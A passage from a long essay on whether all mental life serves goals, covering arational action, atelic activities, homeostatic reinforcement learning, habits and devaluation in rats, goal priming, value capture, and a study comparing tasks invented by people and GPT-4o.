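She was challenging the view, which philosophers associate with David Hume, that a desire and a belief explain every intentional action. For example, John presses a switch because he wants light and believes that pressing it will give him light. *The explanatory role of being rational* (2009) explains that, on this view, movements with some other kind of cause merely happen to a person. Hursthouse replied that her cases involve no suitable belief. The widower doesn't think, "I want to express my grief, and this is how to do it," and he doesn't expect to enjoy himself.

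Michael Smith, who defends the Humean view, proposed a simpler desire and belief. The widower wants to roll in the clothes and believes that he can do so by doing just what he is doing. His grief explains why he has the desire. Smith admits that the desire and belief alone are a "distinctly unsatisfying" explanation. Peter Goldie tried to improve on it by adding a wish. Jane would like to scratch out Joan's eyes but is too civilised to do it, so she imagines it while scratching the photograph. Scarantino and Nielsen object that people imagine many things without acting them out. Goldie's account also doesn't cover someone who kicks a table in anger, since the table doesn't stand for anybody, and Goldie concedes that Hursthouse may be right about such cases.

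Scarantino and Nielsen themselves hold that an emotion is a tendency to act in a certain way that takes priority over other things. Some arational actions pursue the emotion's usual aim. Others, such as a man kicking the table because he cannot hit his boss, resemble what animals do when something blocks or conflicts with what they are trying to do.

Smith's reply may save the Humean view, but it does little to support the claim that all action serves goals. If wanting to do what one is doing counts as having a goal, the claim means only that people who act intentionally want to do what they are doing. James's test is more informative, and it divides Hursthouse's examples. If Jane finds the scissors drawer locked, she will look for a pen. Her end, ruining the photograph, is fixed, even if it achieves nothing else. Someone who jumps for joy isn't trying to bring about any state of affairs,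 and wouldn't look for another method if the ceiling were too low. The same is true of doodling during a phone call, which *Reasons, Desire and Intentional Actions* mentions as something people arguably do intentionally but for no reason.

### Walking for its own sake

Doodling and jumping for joy are brief, but people also spend whole afternoons on activities that don't aim at an end result. In *Midlife* (2017), the philosopher Kieran Setiya calls such activities atelic and contrasts them with telic ones, from the Greek word *telos*, or end. Walking home is telic because it aims at a final state, being at home, and is finished once you get there. Going for a walk is atelic because you can stop, but there is no point at which you have completed it. If a phone call interrupts two walkers after ten minutes, the one who was heading home has not walked home, but the other has been for a short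 walk.

Setiya's interest in the distinction is practical. Someone who cares only about telic activities has to wait for satisfaction until she succeeds, and success then ends the activity she cared about. He suggests paying more attention to atelic activities, which we can't use up. The two kinds of activity often go together, as when a man enjoys cooking while he makes dinner.

McDougall thought all action was goal-seeking, but he gave a good answer to the objection that the woman out for a walk is really pursuing pleasure. People strive for food, knowledge or revenge, and the pleasure is usually incidental. They also do things they expect to bring more pain than pleasure. Likewise, the walker may enjoy walking because she wants to walk, and she might carry on in the rain.

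A better reply is that she has the goal of still being on her walk in five minutes. She steps round puddles and takes the path by the river because it is longer, so she does adapt her means to something. But she is not taking these steps for the sake of later ones, since she is already doing what she wants. She walks for the sake of walking, so she has what philosophers call a final end. So everyone who goes for a walk may act for an end without all of them aiming at a future outcome.

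### Love and appreciation

In "Love as a Moral Emotion" (1999), the philosopher David Velleman argued that love need not aim at doing anything. Others had defined love by what the lover wants, such as to be with the other person or to benefit them. Velleman observed that you can love a cranky grandfather or a meddling aunt without wanting their company. He described love as an awareness of another person's value that lowers our emotional defences against them. People who love someone usually want to help them, but he considered this desire an effect of love rather than love itself.

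Harry Frankfurt, by contrast, held that love consists largely in caring about the good of the person one loves. It would be hard to believe a man who said he loved his sister but didn't mind whether she was ill. This is a serious objection to separating love from desire altogether, but it doesn't show that love serves a goal. When a father saves for his daughter's education, the saving serves a goal he has because he loves her, but his love is not a means to that goal. A widow can also go on loving her husband when she no longer believes she can do anything to help him.

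Appreciation is a simpler case because it needn't produce any goals. A painter may study a mountain in order to paint it, but a train passenger can see that it is beautiful and do nothing about it, and if a tunnel then blocks her view, she hasn't failed at anything.

### Conscious experience

The passenger also experiences the mountain, and some experiences seem to have even less to do with goals. A person lying on a beach feels the sun on her face whether or not she is trying to get warm. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness, which is having any experience at all, is different from intelligence, which is the ability to do things, including achieving goals flexibly. An animal can suffer without being clever, for example. Seth thinks people expect artificial intelligence to become conscious as it becomes more capable because intelligence and consciousness go together in humans.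 He also suspects that consciousness depends on being alive, which is a more controversial claim than that consciousness and intelligence are different.

Functionalists disagree with Seth about what consciousness is. They hold that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that makes people wince, pull away and want it to stop. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed one such theory, in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, including speech, memory and planning. If that is right, a system that could do everything a person's brain does would be conscious, whatever it was made of, and consciousness would be closely tied to the abilities people use to pursue goals.

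But information can be available for planning without anyone using it to plan. The woman on the beach could use the warmth on her face to decide when to move into the shade, and she may never do so. Functionalism therefore doesn't imply that every experience serves a goal. (The "function" in its name means a pattern of causes and effects, which may benefit nobody.)

Evidence from brain damage also suggests that experience and goal pursuit are partly separable. People with blindsight, who have lost part of their visual cortex, say they see nothing in part of their field of view but can often point to objects there when asked to guess. They achieve a goal using visual information that they don't report experiencing. In the 1980s the neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described patients with damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, who could sit for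 hours doing nothing without getting bored. They remained conscious and could answer questions, and some said that their minds had been blank. They could still pursue goals when other people prompted them, but they formed hardly any of their own.

### Functions and the word "goal"

Defenders of the general claim can reply that the activity in each of these cases has a function. Daydreams may rehearse plans, displays of anger may frighten rivals, and love may keep parents with their children. Klinger argues that any activity that takes up to half of our conscious thinking must have helped our species to survive. Animals survive and reproduce by successfully pursuing things such as food and mates, so he concludes that every human adaptation must have evolved to serve the pursuit of goals, directly or indirectly.

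The first step of this argument is too quick, because something can be constant and have no function. The heart thumps all day, but natural selection favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because they make a sound. Mind-wandering might similarly be a by-product of the useful ability to think about things that aren't present.

Mildner and Tamir looked for more direct evidence that wandering thoughts have a function. They asked 1,679 people to speak or type whatever came into their minds, and used software to find where participants changed the subject. They reasoned from research on foraging, in which an animal that eats berries should leave a bush when the berries run low and move to a fuller one. If wandering thoughts serve current goals, people should change the subject when their thoughts become less relevant to those goals, and the new subject should start out highly relevant.

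The study ran from April 2020 to May 2021, so Mildner and Tamir used words about the pandemic as a sign of one concern that most people shared. As predicted, these words were most common just after a change of subject and then became rarer. But they became more common again before the next change, when they should have been rarest. The prediction about memory was more accurate. If mind-wandering helps the brain store memories, people should change the subject when they run out of details about particular events, and the amount of detail did fall before each change and rise after it. The effects were small, and the study didn't test whether anyone's memory improved. Counting pandemic words would also miss a person's other goals. Still, the results fit memory storage, which nobody has in mind while daydreaming, at least as well as they fit the pursuit of goals.

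People may do something for a reason other than its function. Venkatesh Rao argues in *Intelligence Reconsidered* (2017) that curiosity probably evolved because exploration was useful, but that people go on thinking about interesting things because they enjoy it, just as they have sex without wanting children. He adds that once an activity has its own motive, it can go well beyond its original function. A mathematician, for example, can spend her life on a problem with no bearing on anyone's survival. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, argues that even purposive actions need one of two kinds of explanation, depending on whether the agent acts because she is aware of reasons for what she does.

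So the answer depends on how widely we use the word *goal*. If it covers every function, then mind-wandering serves a goal if it strengthens memories, and so does love if it keeps families together. But sweating and digestion serve goals in this sense too, so the claim is no longer specific to minds. It is also very hard to refute, because if one proposed function turns out to be wrong, there may be another that nobody has thought of. James would not have accepted this defence. He noted that plants grow and animals digest in ways that benefit them, and that this might be blind mechanism. He looked for mind where the idea of a future result helps to bring that result about.

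If *goal* means a represented future outcome that guides sustained behaviour, as it does here, the claim that all mental life serves goals is a substantive claim about minds, but it is false. The student's thoughts about the dog don't serve a goal, and neither do jumping for joy, loving someone who has died or feeling the sun on one's face. Some of the other cases, such as Jane's attack on the photograph and the passenger's decision to daydream, do serve goals.

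A defender might propose a meaning in between, that all mental life reflects what a person cares about. This is more plausible, since it fits the widower's grief, the father's love and the listeners who noticed words about their own goals. But a tune can stick in someone's head even if she neither likes it nor associates it with anything. Caring about something is also different from having a goal. The father cared about his daughter before he had any plans for her education, and he will still care about her after she graduates.

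## How needs, learning and other people give us goals

People are born needing food, water and warmth, and later acquire goals such as paying for a daughter's education. The simplest account of where goals come from starts with these basic needs. In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that a need creates a drive, and that animals repeat whatever reduces the drive. His theory dominated the study of motivation for about two decades, but critics found behaviour that it couldn't explain. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) rebuilt the theory with the mathematics of reinforcement learning.

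### Reward as a fall in drive

Most work on reinforcement learning assumes the reward is supplied from outside, like the points a programmer assigns in a game. A rat receives no such points for eating. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, call this the reward paradox. The taste of an apple is a sensation like any other, so an animal has to work out for itself what the apple is worth.

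Keramati and Gutkin's answer begins with set points, the ideal levels of quantities that the body regulates, such as temperature and blood sugar. Drive measures how far the body is from its set points, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive:

reward = drive before − drive after

If drive is the square of the distance between a rat's energy level and its set point, a rat with a level of 4 and a set point of 10 has a drive of 36. Three units of food raise its level to 7 and cut its drive to 9, so they are worth 27, the amount by which drive falls. The next three units bring the rat to its set point and are worth only 9. Another three would push its level to 13 and its drive back up to 9, so they are worth −9. Food is also worth more to a hungrier rat. If the rat had started at 1, the first three units would have been worth 45.

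Keramati and Gutkin's formula also combines several needs. One version of it, for hunger and thirst, is

drive = √(food distance⁴ + water distance⁴)

If the rat isn't thirsty, this is the squared distance from before. If its water level is also 6 units too low, its drive starts at 50.9, and the first three units of food reduce it to 37.1. The food is now worth 13.8 instead of 27, although the rat is just as hungry. Needs also compete in real animals. For example, hunger reduces sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

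Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that seeks this kind of reward will also keep its body as stable as it can, provided that it gives less weight to later rewards. Suppose a rat at its set point of 10 fasts until its level falls to 4, then returns to 10 in two meals. The fast subtracts 36 from its total reward and the meals add 27 and 9, so the total is zero, the same as if it had never fasted. (The bonuses that stopped the simulated runner from gaining by slowing down and speeding up cancel out in the same way.) But if each step reduces the weight of a reward by 10 per cent, the meals add only 31.6, and the rat does better by staying near its set point.

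Anticipation was one problem for Hull's theory. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a signal each day and then injected them with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The animals' temperature fell on the first day, but over eight days the fall gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the researchers gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm up in advance, when they had no deficit and so, in Hull's theory, no drive to reduce. On Keramati and Gutkin's account, warming up early is worthwhile because it prevents a larger deviation later.

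Another problem was that thirsty animals will work for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates a reward from taste and smell, without waiting for digestion. The estimate can be wrong, which would explain why animals work for saccharin, a sweetener without calories. To explain overeating, they add a bonus for very tasty food. With a bonus of 12, the rat's third helping is worth 3 instead of −9, so the rat eats past its set point. The bonus fits the behaviour, but adding it means accepting that animals seek some food for reasons unrelated to need.

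Most of this evidence consists of simulations that reproduce already known behaviour. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* has since applied the theory to the brain's response to salt.

A creature could do all this without having a goal. It might peck a key because pecking has been rewarded before, without representing the water that follows. To find out whether an animal is working *for* something, researchers have to change how much the animal values it.

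### What rats learn about food

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson devised the standard test, outcome devaluation, in the early 1980s. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the version for rats. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets unwanted by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats some. Finally, they return the rat to the lever but give it no pellets, so it can't learn anything new from the results of pressing. If it presses less than before, it must know that the lever produces pellets and take into account that it no longer wants them.

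After moderate training, rats press less for food they no longer want, which is good evidence that they represent the outcome. After long training, they keep pressing out of habit. But rats may not always progress simply from goals to habits. Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, tested rats after 2, 8 or 16 days of training, and only those with 8 days pressed less for unwanted food. So a rat that keeps pressing might have formed a habit, or it might be at an early stage in which the outcome doesn't yet guide its behavior.

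A rat that knows what the lever produces may still not know what the product is worth. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for pellets and the other for sugar water. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. Sugar water would have helped, but the rats worked harder for it only if they had already had a chance to drink it while thirsty. Similarly, rats that learn to press for food when hungry don't immediately slow down when they are full, and rats that learn when full don't immediately speed up when they are hungry. They adjust after eating the food in their new state. (In the devaluation test, rats that eat their fill of pellets get this experience before they return to the lever.)

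Dickinson and Bernard Balleine called this process incentive learning, and *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* also reports it in mice. A need gives an animal a goal only after the animal has learned that a particular food or drink is good to have in that state. Similarly, an overtired child may fight going to bed because he hasn't learned that sleep would make him feel better.

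These results complicate Keramati and Gutkin's theory. If the rats could calculate how rewarding the drink would be from their current thirst and the water in it, they should have worked harder for the drink immediately. The theory can explain the delay if animals have to learn how well each outcome relieves each need, and can learn this only while they have that need.

### Wanting and liking

Rats can like food without being motivated to eat it. They have recognisable facial reactions to tastes, licking their lips at sweet things and gaping at bitter ones. When the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's group destroyed most of the brain chemical dopamine in rats, the rats still licked their lips at sugar but lost the motivation to eat. Until the late 1980s, Berridge had assumed that wanting something and liking it went together, as he recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*. Like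 most of his colleagues, he had also thought that dopamine produced the pleasure.

*Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reviews later experiments with similar results. Rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet rewards and work harder for food, and rats with reduced dopamine do the opposite, but neither group's "liking" reactions reliably change.

Berridge puts "wanting" in quotation marks because he means something narrower than ordinary desire: an urge set off by a cue, such as the smell of a bakery. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* contrasts this with ordinary wanting, in which people can say what they want. Berridge explains, in a passage quoted in *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder*, that "wanting" need not involve a conscious goal. He and Terry Robinson used the distinction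 to explain addiction. Repeated drug use makes the "wanting" system more sensitive, so a cue can trigger a strong urge in someone who no longer enjoys the drug. Such an urge can also conflict with a goal. For example, a former smoker who is determined never to smoke again may still feel drawn to a packet on a friend's table.

Edmund Rolls, another neuroscientist, thinks a single reward can explain both wanting and liking. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, he points out that people who have eaten enough of one food rate its pleasantness at zero and stop trying to get it, but usually stay interested in other foods. But Berridge can accept that wanting and liking normally change together, since his evidence that they can separate comes from interfering with dopamine directly. Rolls's view is more plausible for some cases of addiction, because someone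 who keeps taking a drug she no longer enjoys may be acting from habit.

### Habits in people

Habits have been surprisingly hard to create in human volunteers. According to de Wit and colleagues, only one published experiment, reported by Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues in 2009, had done so by extending people's training. Participants pressed keys for two kinds of snack, over either one day or three, and then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Those with three days of training were more likely to keep pressing for the snack they no longer wanted.

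De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the same effect in five experiments between 2011 and 2016. In one of them, 74 students learned to prevent a mild shock to the left or right wrist by pressing a pedal on the same side. Some had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students so, and checked whether they still pressed the pedal on that side. A second experiment used a loud noise in place of the shock, a third used a game with rewards, and the last two repeated Tricomi's procedure. Longer training didn't make people's responses more habitual in any of the five experiments. Small samples are unlikely to explain this, at least in the repeats of Tricomi's study. Her effect was so large that 16 people should usually have been enough to detect it, and de Wit's team aimed for at least 24 in each group.

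Later studies have had more success producing habits in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* moved the training into a game on people's phones and found that longer training did produce habits. But the most engaged players, who got more training and rewards, were more likely to stop once the outcome lost its value. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* produced inflexible responses within about an hour, but had to exclude roughly half of the participants in one experiment and 30 per cent in another. Nobody has yet checked whether its measure predicts habits in daily life.

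Everyday habits may also be much stronger than any people can form in a laboratory. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* cites a study in which planning a specific response to a specific cue disrupted a reaction people had practised for five days, but didn't stop smokers from smoking.

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding after an outcome has lost its value, and many researchers had taken this as a sign of overactive habits. De Wit and colleagues conclude from their failures that if these tests hardly detect habits in healthy people, the patients' problem may be that their goals have too little control over what they do. Inferring a person's goals from her routines calls for the same caution, since a woman who buys the same newspaper every morning may have stopped wanting to read it years ago.

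### How goals change what things are worth

An animal's needs help determine its goals, and its goals also determine what other things are worth to it. Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino (2021), in *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, asked 30 people to imagine they had crash-landed on a desert island with 120 objects. The participants rated how useful each object would be for lighting a fire and for anchoring a boat. A wooden chair is good for a fire but no use as an anchor, and across all the objects the two sets of ratings were almost unrelated. The next day, the participants chose between two objects at a time for one goal or the other. Their ratings for the current goal predicted their choices, and neither their ratings for the other goal nor the objects' monetary value improved the prediction.

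How fast people choose depends on their goals too. Psychologists knew that people choose the best of several products faster when all of them are attractive. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, also asked people to choose the worst of four products, and found that they were then slower when all the products were attractive. People were faster when the products fitted the instruction better, whereas many psychologists had thought the prospect of reward sped them up. Brain regions that track value responded both to this fit and to how attractive the products were overall.

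In *Value signals guide abstraction during learning*, Aurelio Cortese, Benedetto De Martino and their colleagues conclude that value is more than a record of reward and is better understood as a concept the brain constructs for the task at hand. In the island and product experiments, though, the researchers supplied the goals, so the results show what happens to values once a person has a goal, but not how she might have come to have it.

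Juechems and Summerfield try to connect such goals to bodily needs. They propose that people acquire new set points for things like professional status or financial security, and find it rewarding to get closer to them. A student who decides to become a lawyer can study for her exams and turn down a party because that brings her closer to law school, without comparing every possible future. As evidence, they cite a study of New York taxi drivers who seemed to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on busy days when they could have earned more. That finding is disputed, because the economist Henry Farber later analysed five years of records for all the city's taxis and found that drivers mostly worked longer when earnings were higher.

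They also cite an experiment in which people ran a virtual zoo and earned money based on the number of whichever animal they had fewer of, so two lions and six elephants earned two units. Participants tended to choose the animal they were short of, and activity in part of the frontal lobe reflected how unbalanced their zoo was. This shows that people can keep track of an imbalance between two totals. It is weaker evidence that they try to balance their careers and friendships in the same way, because participants earned more by keeping the animals in balance.

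Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge a gap in the proposal. If things are rewarding because they bring people closer to a goal, it is circular to say that people choose their goals for the reward. Perhaps needs lead to simple goals, which lead to more complex ones, as when someone needs food, therefore money, and therefore a job. But that doesn't explain why anyone wants to climb a mountain. They mention friends, colleagues and advertising as other sources of goals, but conclude that "we do not know how goals are computed".

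### Catching goals from other people

In 2004 Henk Aarts, Peter Gollwitzer and Ran Hassin proposed that people automatically take on goals they see others pursue, and called this goal contagion. In one experiment, students read about a young man planning a holiday. In one version he was first going to work on a farm, which suggests that he wanted money, and in the other he was first going to do volunteer work. The students then did a computer task, and if there was time left they could play for money. Those who had read about the farm worked through the task faster. The effect was stronger in students who were short of money, so the story may have reminded them of a goal they already had.

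In 2021, Hilmar Brohmer and colleagues combined 48 results of this kind, from about 4,750 participants. On average, people who had seen someone pursue a goal scored 0.30 standard deviations higher on measures of that goal than people who hadn't. But journals are more likely to publish positive results, and one correction for this reduced the figure to 0.15, with a margin of error that included zero. At 0.15, the typical person who had seen the goal pursued would score higher than 56 per cent of those who hadn't. Any automatic effect is therefore small. People do take up goals from others in more deliberate ways, as when a friend persuades someone to sign up for a marathon.

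Goal priming is a similar idea in which the influence comes from words. John Bargh and his colleagues published the best-known experiments in 2001. Some participants did a word-search puzzle containing words such as "win" and "achieve". They then found more words in later puzzles than the other participants did, apparently without suspecting a connection. The researchers argued that the words had activated a goal and not just an idea, because the effect grew stronger after a few minutes' delay, whereas the influence of an idea usually fades. Participants who had seen the words were also more likely to go back to a puzzle after an interruption.

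In 2013 Christine Harris and her colleagues failed in two attempts to reproduce the effect on performance. But a 2016 meta-analysis by Evan Weingarten and colleagues, covering 133 studies in which people came across words incidentally, found an average effect of about 0.35 standard deviations. With an effect that size, the typical primed person is ahead of 64 per cent of people who weren't primed.

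I would put more weight on studies whose organisers commit in advance to publishing the result. One large study of this kind tested an effect related to goal priming. A 1998 experiment had found that people who first thought about professors scored 13 percentage points higher on a general knowledge quiz than people who thought about football hooligans. When 23 laboratories repeated it with a common plan and almost 4,500 participants, the difference was 0.14 points. This doesn't refute goal priming, because professors are a stereotype and not a goal, but it shows how misleading the early studies in this field could be.

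Even if goal priming is real, it probably isn't where goals come from. Weingarten and colleagues found stronger effects when the priming words concerned a goal people valued, which suggests the words mostly activate goals people already have.

Julie Huang and Bargh nevertheless built a broad theory on this research in *The Selfish Goal* (2014). They compared goals with genes, which can spread even when they harm the organism that carries them. In their view, an active goal directs a person's attention and behaviour towards its own end, sometimes without her awareness and sometimes against her wider interests. The claim about awareness is now doubtful because it relies heavily on priming experiments. Those experiments aren't needed to show that pursuing a goal can go against a person's wider interests, since people often knowingly pursue one goal in ways that set back their others.

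### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen begins *Value Capture* (2024) with a case of this kind. A relative of his went on holiday in Europe with two friends, John and Shelley. She had looked forward to operas and long dinners. But John and Shelley wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps, and refused to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough walking. They also cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily targets. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more.

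He calls this value capture. It happens when someone who has rich and subtle values, or is developing them, enters a setting that offers a simpler version, usually a number, and the simpler version comes to dominate her reasoning. His other examples include grades, citation counts and "likes" on social media. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes an interview in which he says that "the simplified version takes over".

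Value capture differs from Goodhart's law, which concerns how measures fail when people aim at them. John and Shelley's step counts could have captured their values even if the counts were perfectly accurate, because what changed was what they cared about. Nguyen doesn't count it as value capture when people choose a measure as a rough guide, check how well it works and adjust it in light of their fuller values. John would have been using the Fitbit this way if he had worn it to look after his heart and taken it off for the opera.

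Nguyen explains that people are vulnerable because working out what they value is hard, and a ready-made number saves them the trouble. A number is also easier to defend to other people. A head teacher can show parents that exam results rose by 5 per cent, but would find it much harder to show that pupils have become more curious.

His argument relies on examples rather than measurements, so it doesn't establish how common value capture is. In a related experiment, reported in 2016, Jordan Etkin found that people who could see a count of how much they had walked, read or coloured in did more of the activity but enjoyed it less. Seeing a number can therefore change how an activity feels, but the experiment doesn't show that the number replaced anything the participants valued.

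Value capture can also be hard to distinguish from an ordinary change of mind. Perhaps John and Shelley tried operas and walking and found they preferred walking. One way to tell is to ask what they would do if the Fitbit broke. They would still go for their walk if they wanted the exercise or fresh air, but might not bother if they wanted only the steps.

### Goals that fit the person

The psychologist Kennon Sheldon has studied how well people's goals fit them, wherever those goals came from. He asks people to list their goals and rate four reasons for pursuing each one: other people want them to or the situation demands it, they would feel guilty or ashamed if they didn't, they believe it is important, and they enjoy it. The first two reasons feel like pressure, while the last two feel like the person's own. Sheldon adds the ratings for the last two and subtracts the ratings for the first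 two to get a score for what he calls self-concordance.

A law student might rate pressure from her parents at 6 out of 7, guilt at 5, importance at 4 and enjoyment at 2. Her score for becoming a lawyer is (4 + 2) − (6 + 5) = −5. A classmate who enjoys the work and feels little pressure could score +8 for the same goal.

In 1999 Sheldon and Andrew Elliot reported that students with more self-concordant goals kept working at them for longer over a semester, and so were more likely to achieve them. Their well-being also rose more when they succeeded. These studies mostly don't assign goals at random, so self-concordance scores may partly reflect something else. For example, a cheerful student may give more positive reasons for everything she does and also make better progress.

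Sheldon and Lawrence Krieger later found signs that institutions can draw people away from goals that suit them. They followed American law students through their first year and found that their well-being and their interest in the work for its own sake declined. The students who arrived with the most interest earned the highest grades, and students with high grades then tended to move away from public service towards better-paid and more stressful careers. This looks a lot like value capture, although some of these students may have discovered that they had more options.

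A goal that began with someone else can still fit a person well. A boy may practise the piano only because his father insists, and at 30 play every evening because he loves it. Sheldon's score for that goal would have risen from negative to positive, even though the goal came from his father.

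## How people think up goals and choose among them

A seven-year-old walking home from school decides to reach her front door without stepping on a crack. She has a goal, because she represents an outcome and adjusts her steps to bring it about. She doesn't need to do this, nobody suggested it, and nothing will happen if she fails. A minute later she may give it up and try to kick the same stone all the way home.

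Psychologists know little about how people come up with goals like these, because in most experiments the researcher sets the goal. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, note that researchers usually train people to pursue an objective or tell them what it is, and tend to ignore any goals that people bring with them. Setting the goal makes experiments easier to run, because researchers can't mark an answer right or wrong unless they know what the person was trying to do, and people often choose their goals without any outward sign.

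### Arbitrary goals in play

Children invent goals when they play. Molinaro and Collins describe experiments in which children fetched things from around a room. When an adult simply asked for the things, the children fetched them efficiently. When the adult asked them to do it playfully, they added steps that weren't needed to fetch the things, such as following a pattern on the floor. These steps are necessary if the goal has become to fetch the things without leaving the pattern.

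*In praise of folly* (2024), by the psychologists Junyi Chu, Joshua Tenenbaum and Laura Schulz, argues that goals like this are valuable even when they are foolish or impossible, because they give people's thinking some structure. A boy who wants to send his toy giraffe to the moon has a way to tell good ideas from bad ones, since the giraffe has to leave the ground, go up a long way and not fall out. He might think of balloons, a catapult or a seat belt, which might never have occurred to him if an adult had just told him to be creative. Ideas can also outlast the goals that produced them. Alchemists never turned lead into gold, but later chemists used distilling equipment that alchemists had improved.

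Molinaro and Collins admit that researchers still know very little about how inventive goals help people acquire useful skills. A boy who plays at rockets also practises building and talking, but he might learn just as much if someone else had chosen the game. To find out, researchers would have to compare children who invent their goals with children who get the same goals from an adult.

### Invented games as programs

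Guy Davidson and colleagues collected invented goals from adults and described them precisely enough for a computer to use. In *Goals as reward-producing programs* (2025), they gave people an online simulation of a room containing toys such as balls and blocks, and asked them to make up a game for one player with a way of keeping score. They translated 98 of the games into short programs. In words, a simple program of this kind might be:

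- **Setup:** the bin is next to the bed.
- **What counts:** the player holds a ball, then the ball moves without the player holding it, then the ball comes to rest in the bin.
- **Score:** one point each time this happens.

The computer scores a player by applying the program to a record of what she did. If she throws the ball ten times and it lands in the bin four times, she scores 4 points. She could also stand over the bin and drop the ball in ten times for 10 points, unless the program requires her to be by the door when she lets go. Adding that condition makes a new game, and so does replacing the ball with a block. Because the program checks for events in a particular order, it can also express goals that a reward based only on the latest experience can't.

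Davidson and colleagues then built a model that invents games. It learned to give high scores to programs that resembled people's games and low scores to scrambled versions of those games. It searched for many different high-scoring programs, using a quality-diversity method like the one that gave the six-legged robot its collection of walks. Human judges rated the model's games much the same as people's when the games were of the same broad kinds that people had invented. The judges also found games that the model had scored higher more fun and more human-like.

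A program like this specifies what counts as success in a game, but not why anyone would want to play it. In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize such models for leaving out the psychological differences that lead people to set different goals. They looked for those differences in a less restricted task.

### Tasks invented by people and by a language model

Lu and colleagues asked 176 adults to imagine passing the time in a room with 25 or 32 everyday objects. Each participant invented at least three tasks, each with a goal and a scoring system. The imagined room also contained another person for some participants and a mannequin for others. The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. In a second version, they also described one participant's values and style of thinking to the model, to see whether it would invent the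 kinds of task that such a person would.

People who valued new experiences over tradition and security invented tasks that independent judges found somewhat more novel and more fun. Giving GPT-4o their profiles did not reproduce this pattern. Its tasks also differed in content from people's:

| Share of tasks | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with a person's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation and household activities | 32% | 3% | 5% |
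| Music | 1% | 13% | 11% |
| More than one player (when another person was in the room) | 58% | 29% | 24% |

People suggested pillow fights and guessing games, while GPT-4o tended to suggest music and writing. The judges rated GPT-4o's tasks as more novel, more fun and more mentally demanding than people's, but less physically demanding. The comparison may slightly favor GPT-4o, because the judges saw all 575 tasks people invented but only the first task GPT-4o produced for each profile, and first ideas may be better than third ones.

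Lu and colleagues conclude that people's goals come from their values and bodily experience, which a language model lacks. They also mention a simpler explanation that fits their results. Developers train language models to give answers that people rate highly, and someone who asks for ideas would probably rather hear about playing the kalimba (a thumb piano) than tidying the shelves, even if she would end up doing the latter. The study tested only one model, which OpenAI released in 2024, and it compared written ideas, not what people would have done in a real room.

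### What makes one goal better than another

The girl on her way home could avoid the cracks, kick a stone or race a bus, and something has to lead her to choose one. If goals determine what is valuable, it can't simply be that one is more valuable than the others. A wooden chair, for example, is useful for lighting a fire but not for anchoring a boat, so a castaway who hasn't decided which to do can't choose by asking how useful the chair is.

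Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, call this a vicious circularity. Saying that the fire better serves the castaway's further goal of survival doesn't remove the problem, because something then has to make survival a better goal than its rivals, and a still further goal would raise the same question. Another reply is that people weigh what a goal offers against the mental effort of pursuing it. Amir and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why people want what the goal offers. It also doesn't explain why mental effort is the only drawback that counts, when pursuing a goal can also use up food, cause emotional pain and damage friendships.

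Bodily needs and other people can end the regress for some goals. Molinaro and Collins suggest that the circle may also be a real feature of how people develop. A girl who does well at chess finds it rewarding, so she plays again, notices more about the game and sets herself new goals in it. This isn't contradictory, because each choice depends on earlier ones. It could explain how people develop lasting interests, and perhaps how someone comes to pursue a drug compulsively, but not why the girl first tried chess. To explain that, it would help to find something that can make a goal attractive whatever the goal is about.

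### Learning progress

One candidate is learning progress, the rate at which a learner is improving at a task. A simple way to measure it is to compare two sets of attempts:

learning progress = recent success rate − earlier success rate

Suppose a student has tried three kinds of puzzle 20 times each. The first is easy, the second is hard but learnable, and the third has random answers, so nobody can do better than chance.

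| Puzzle | Right in first 10 | Right in last 10 | Overall success rate | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Learnable | 5 | 8 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Impossible | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0 |

If she wants to succeed as often as possible, she will choose the easy puzzle. If she wants a challenge and judges difficulty by her mistakes, she will choose the impossible one and make no progress. If she follows learning progress, she will choose the learnable puzzle until she has mastered it. Her progress on it will then fall to zero and she will look for something else.

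She may care about both success and progress. In that case, we can give each puzzle a utility:

utility = *a* × success rate + *b* × learning progress

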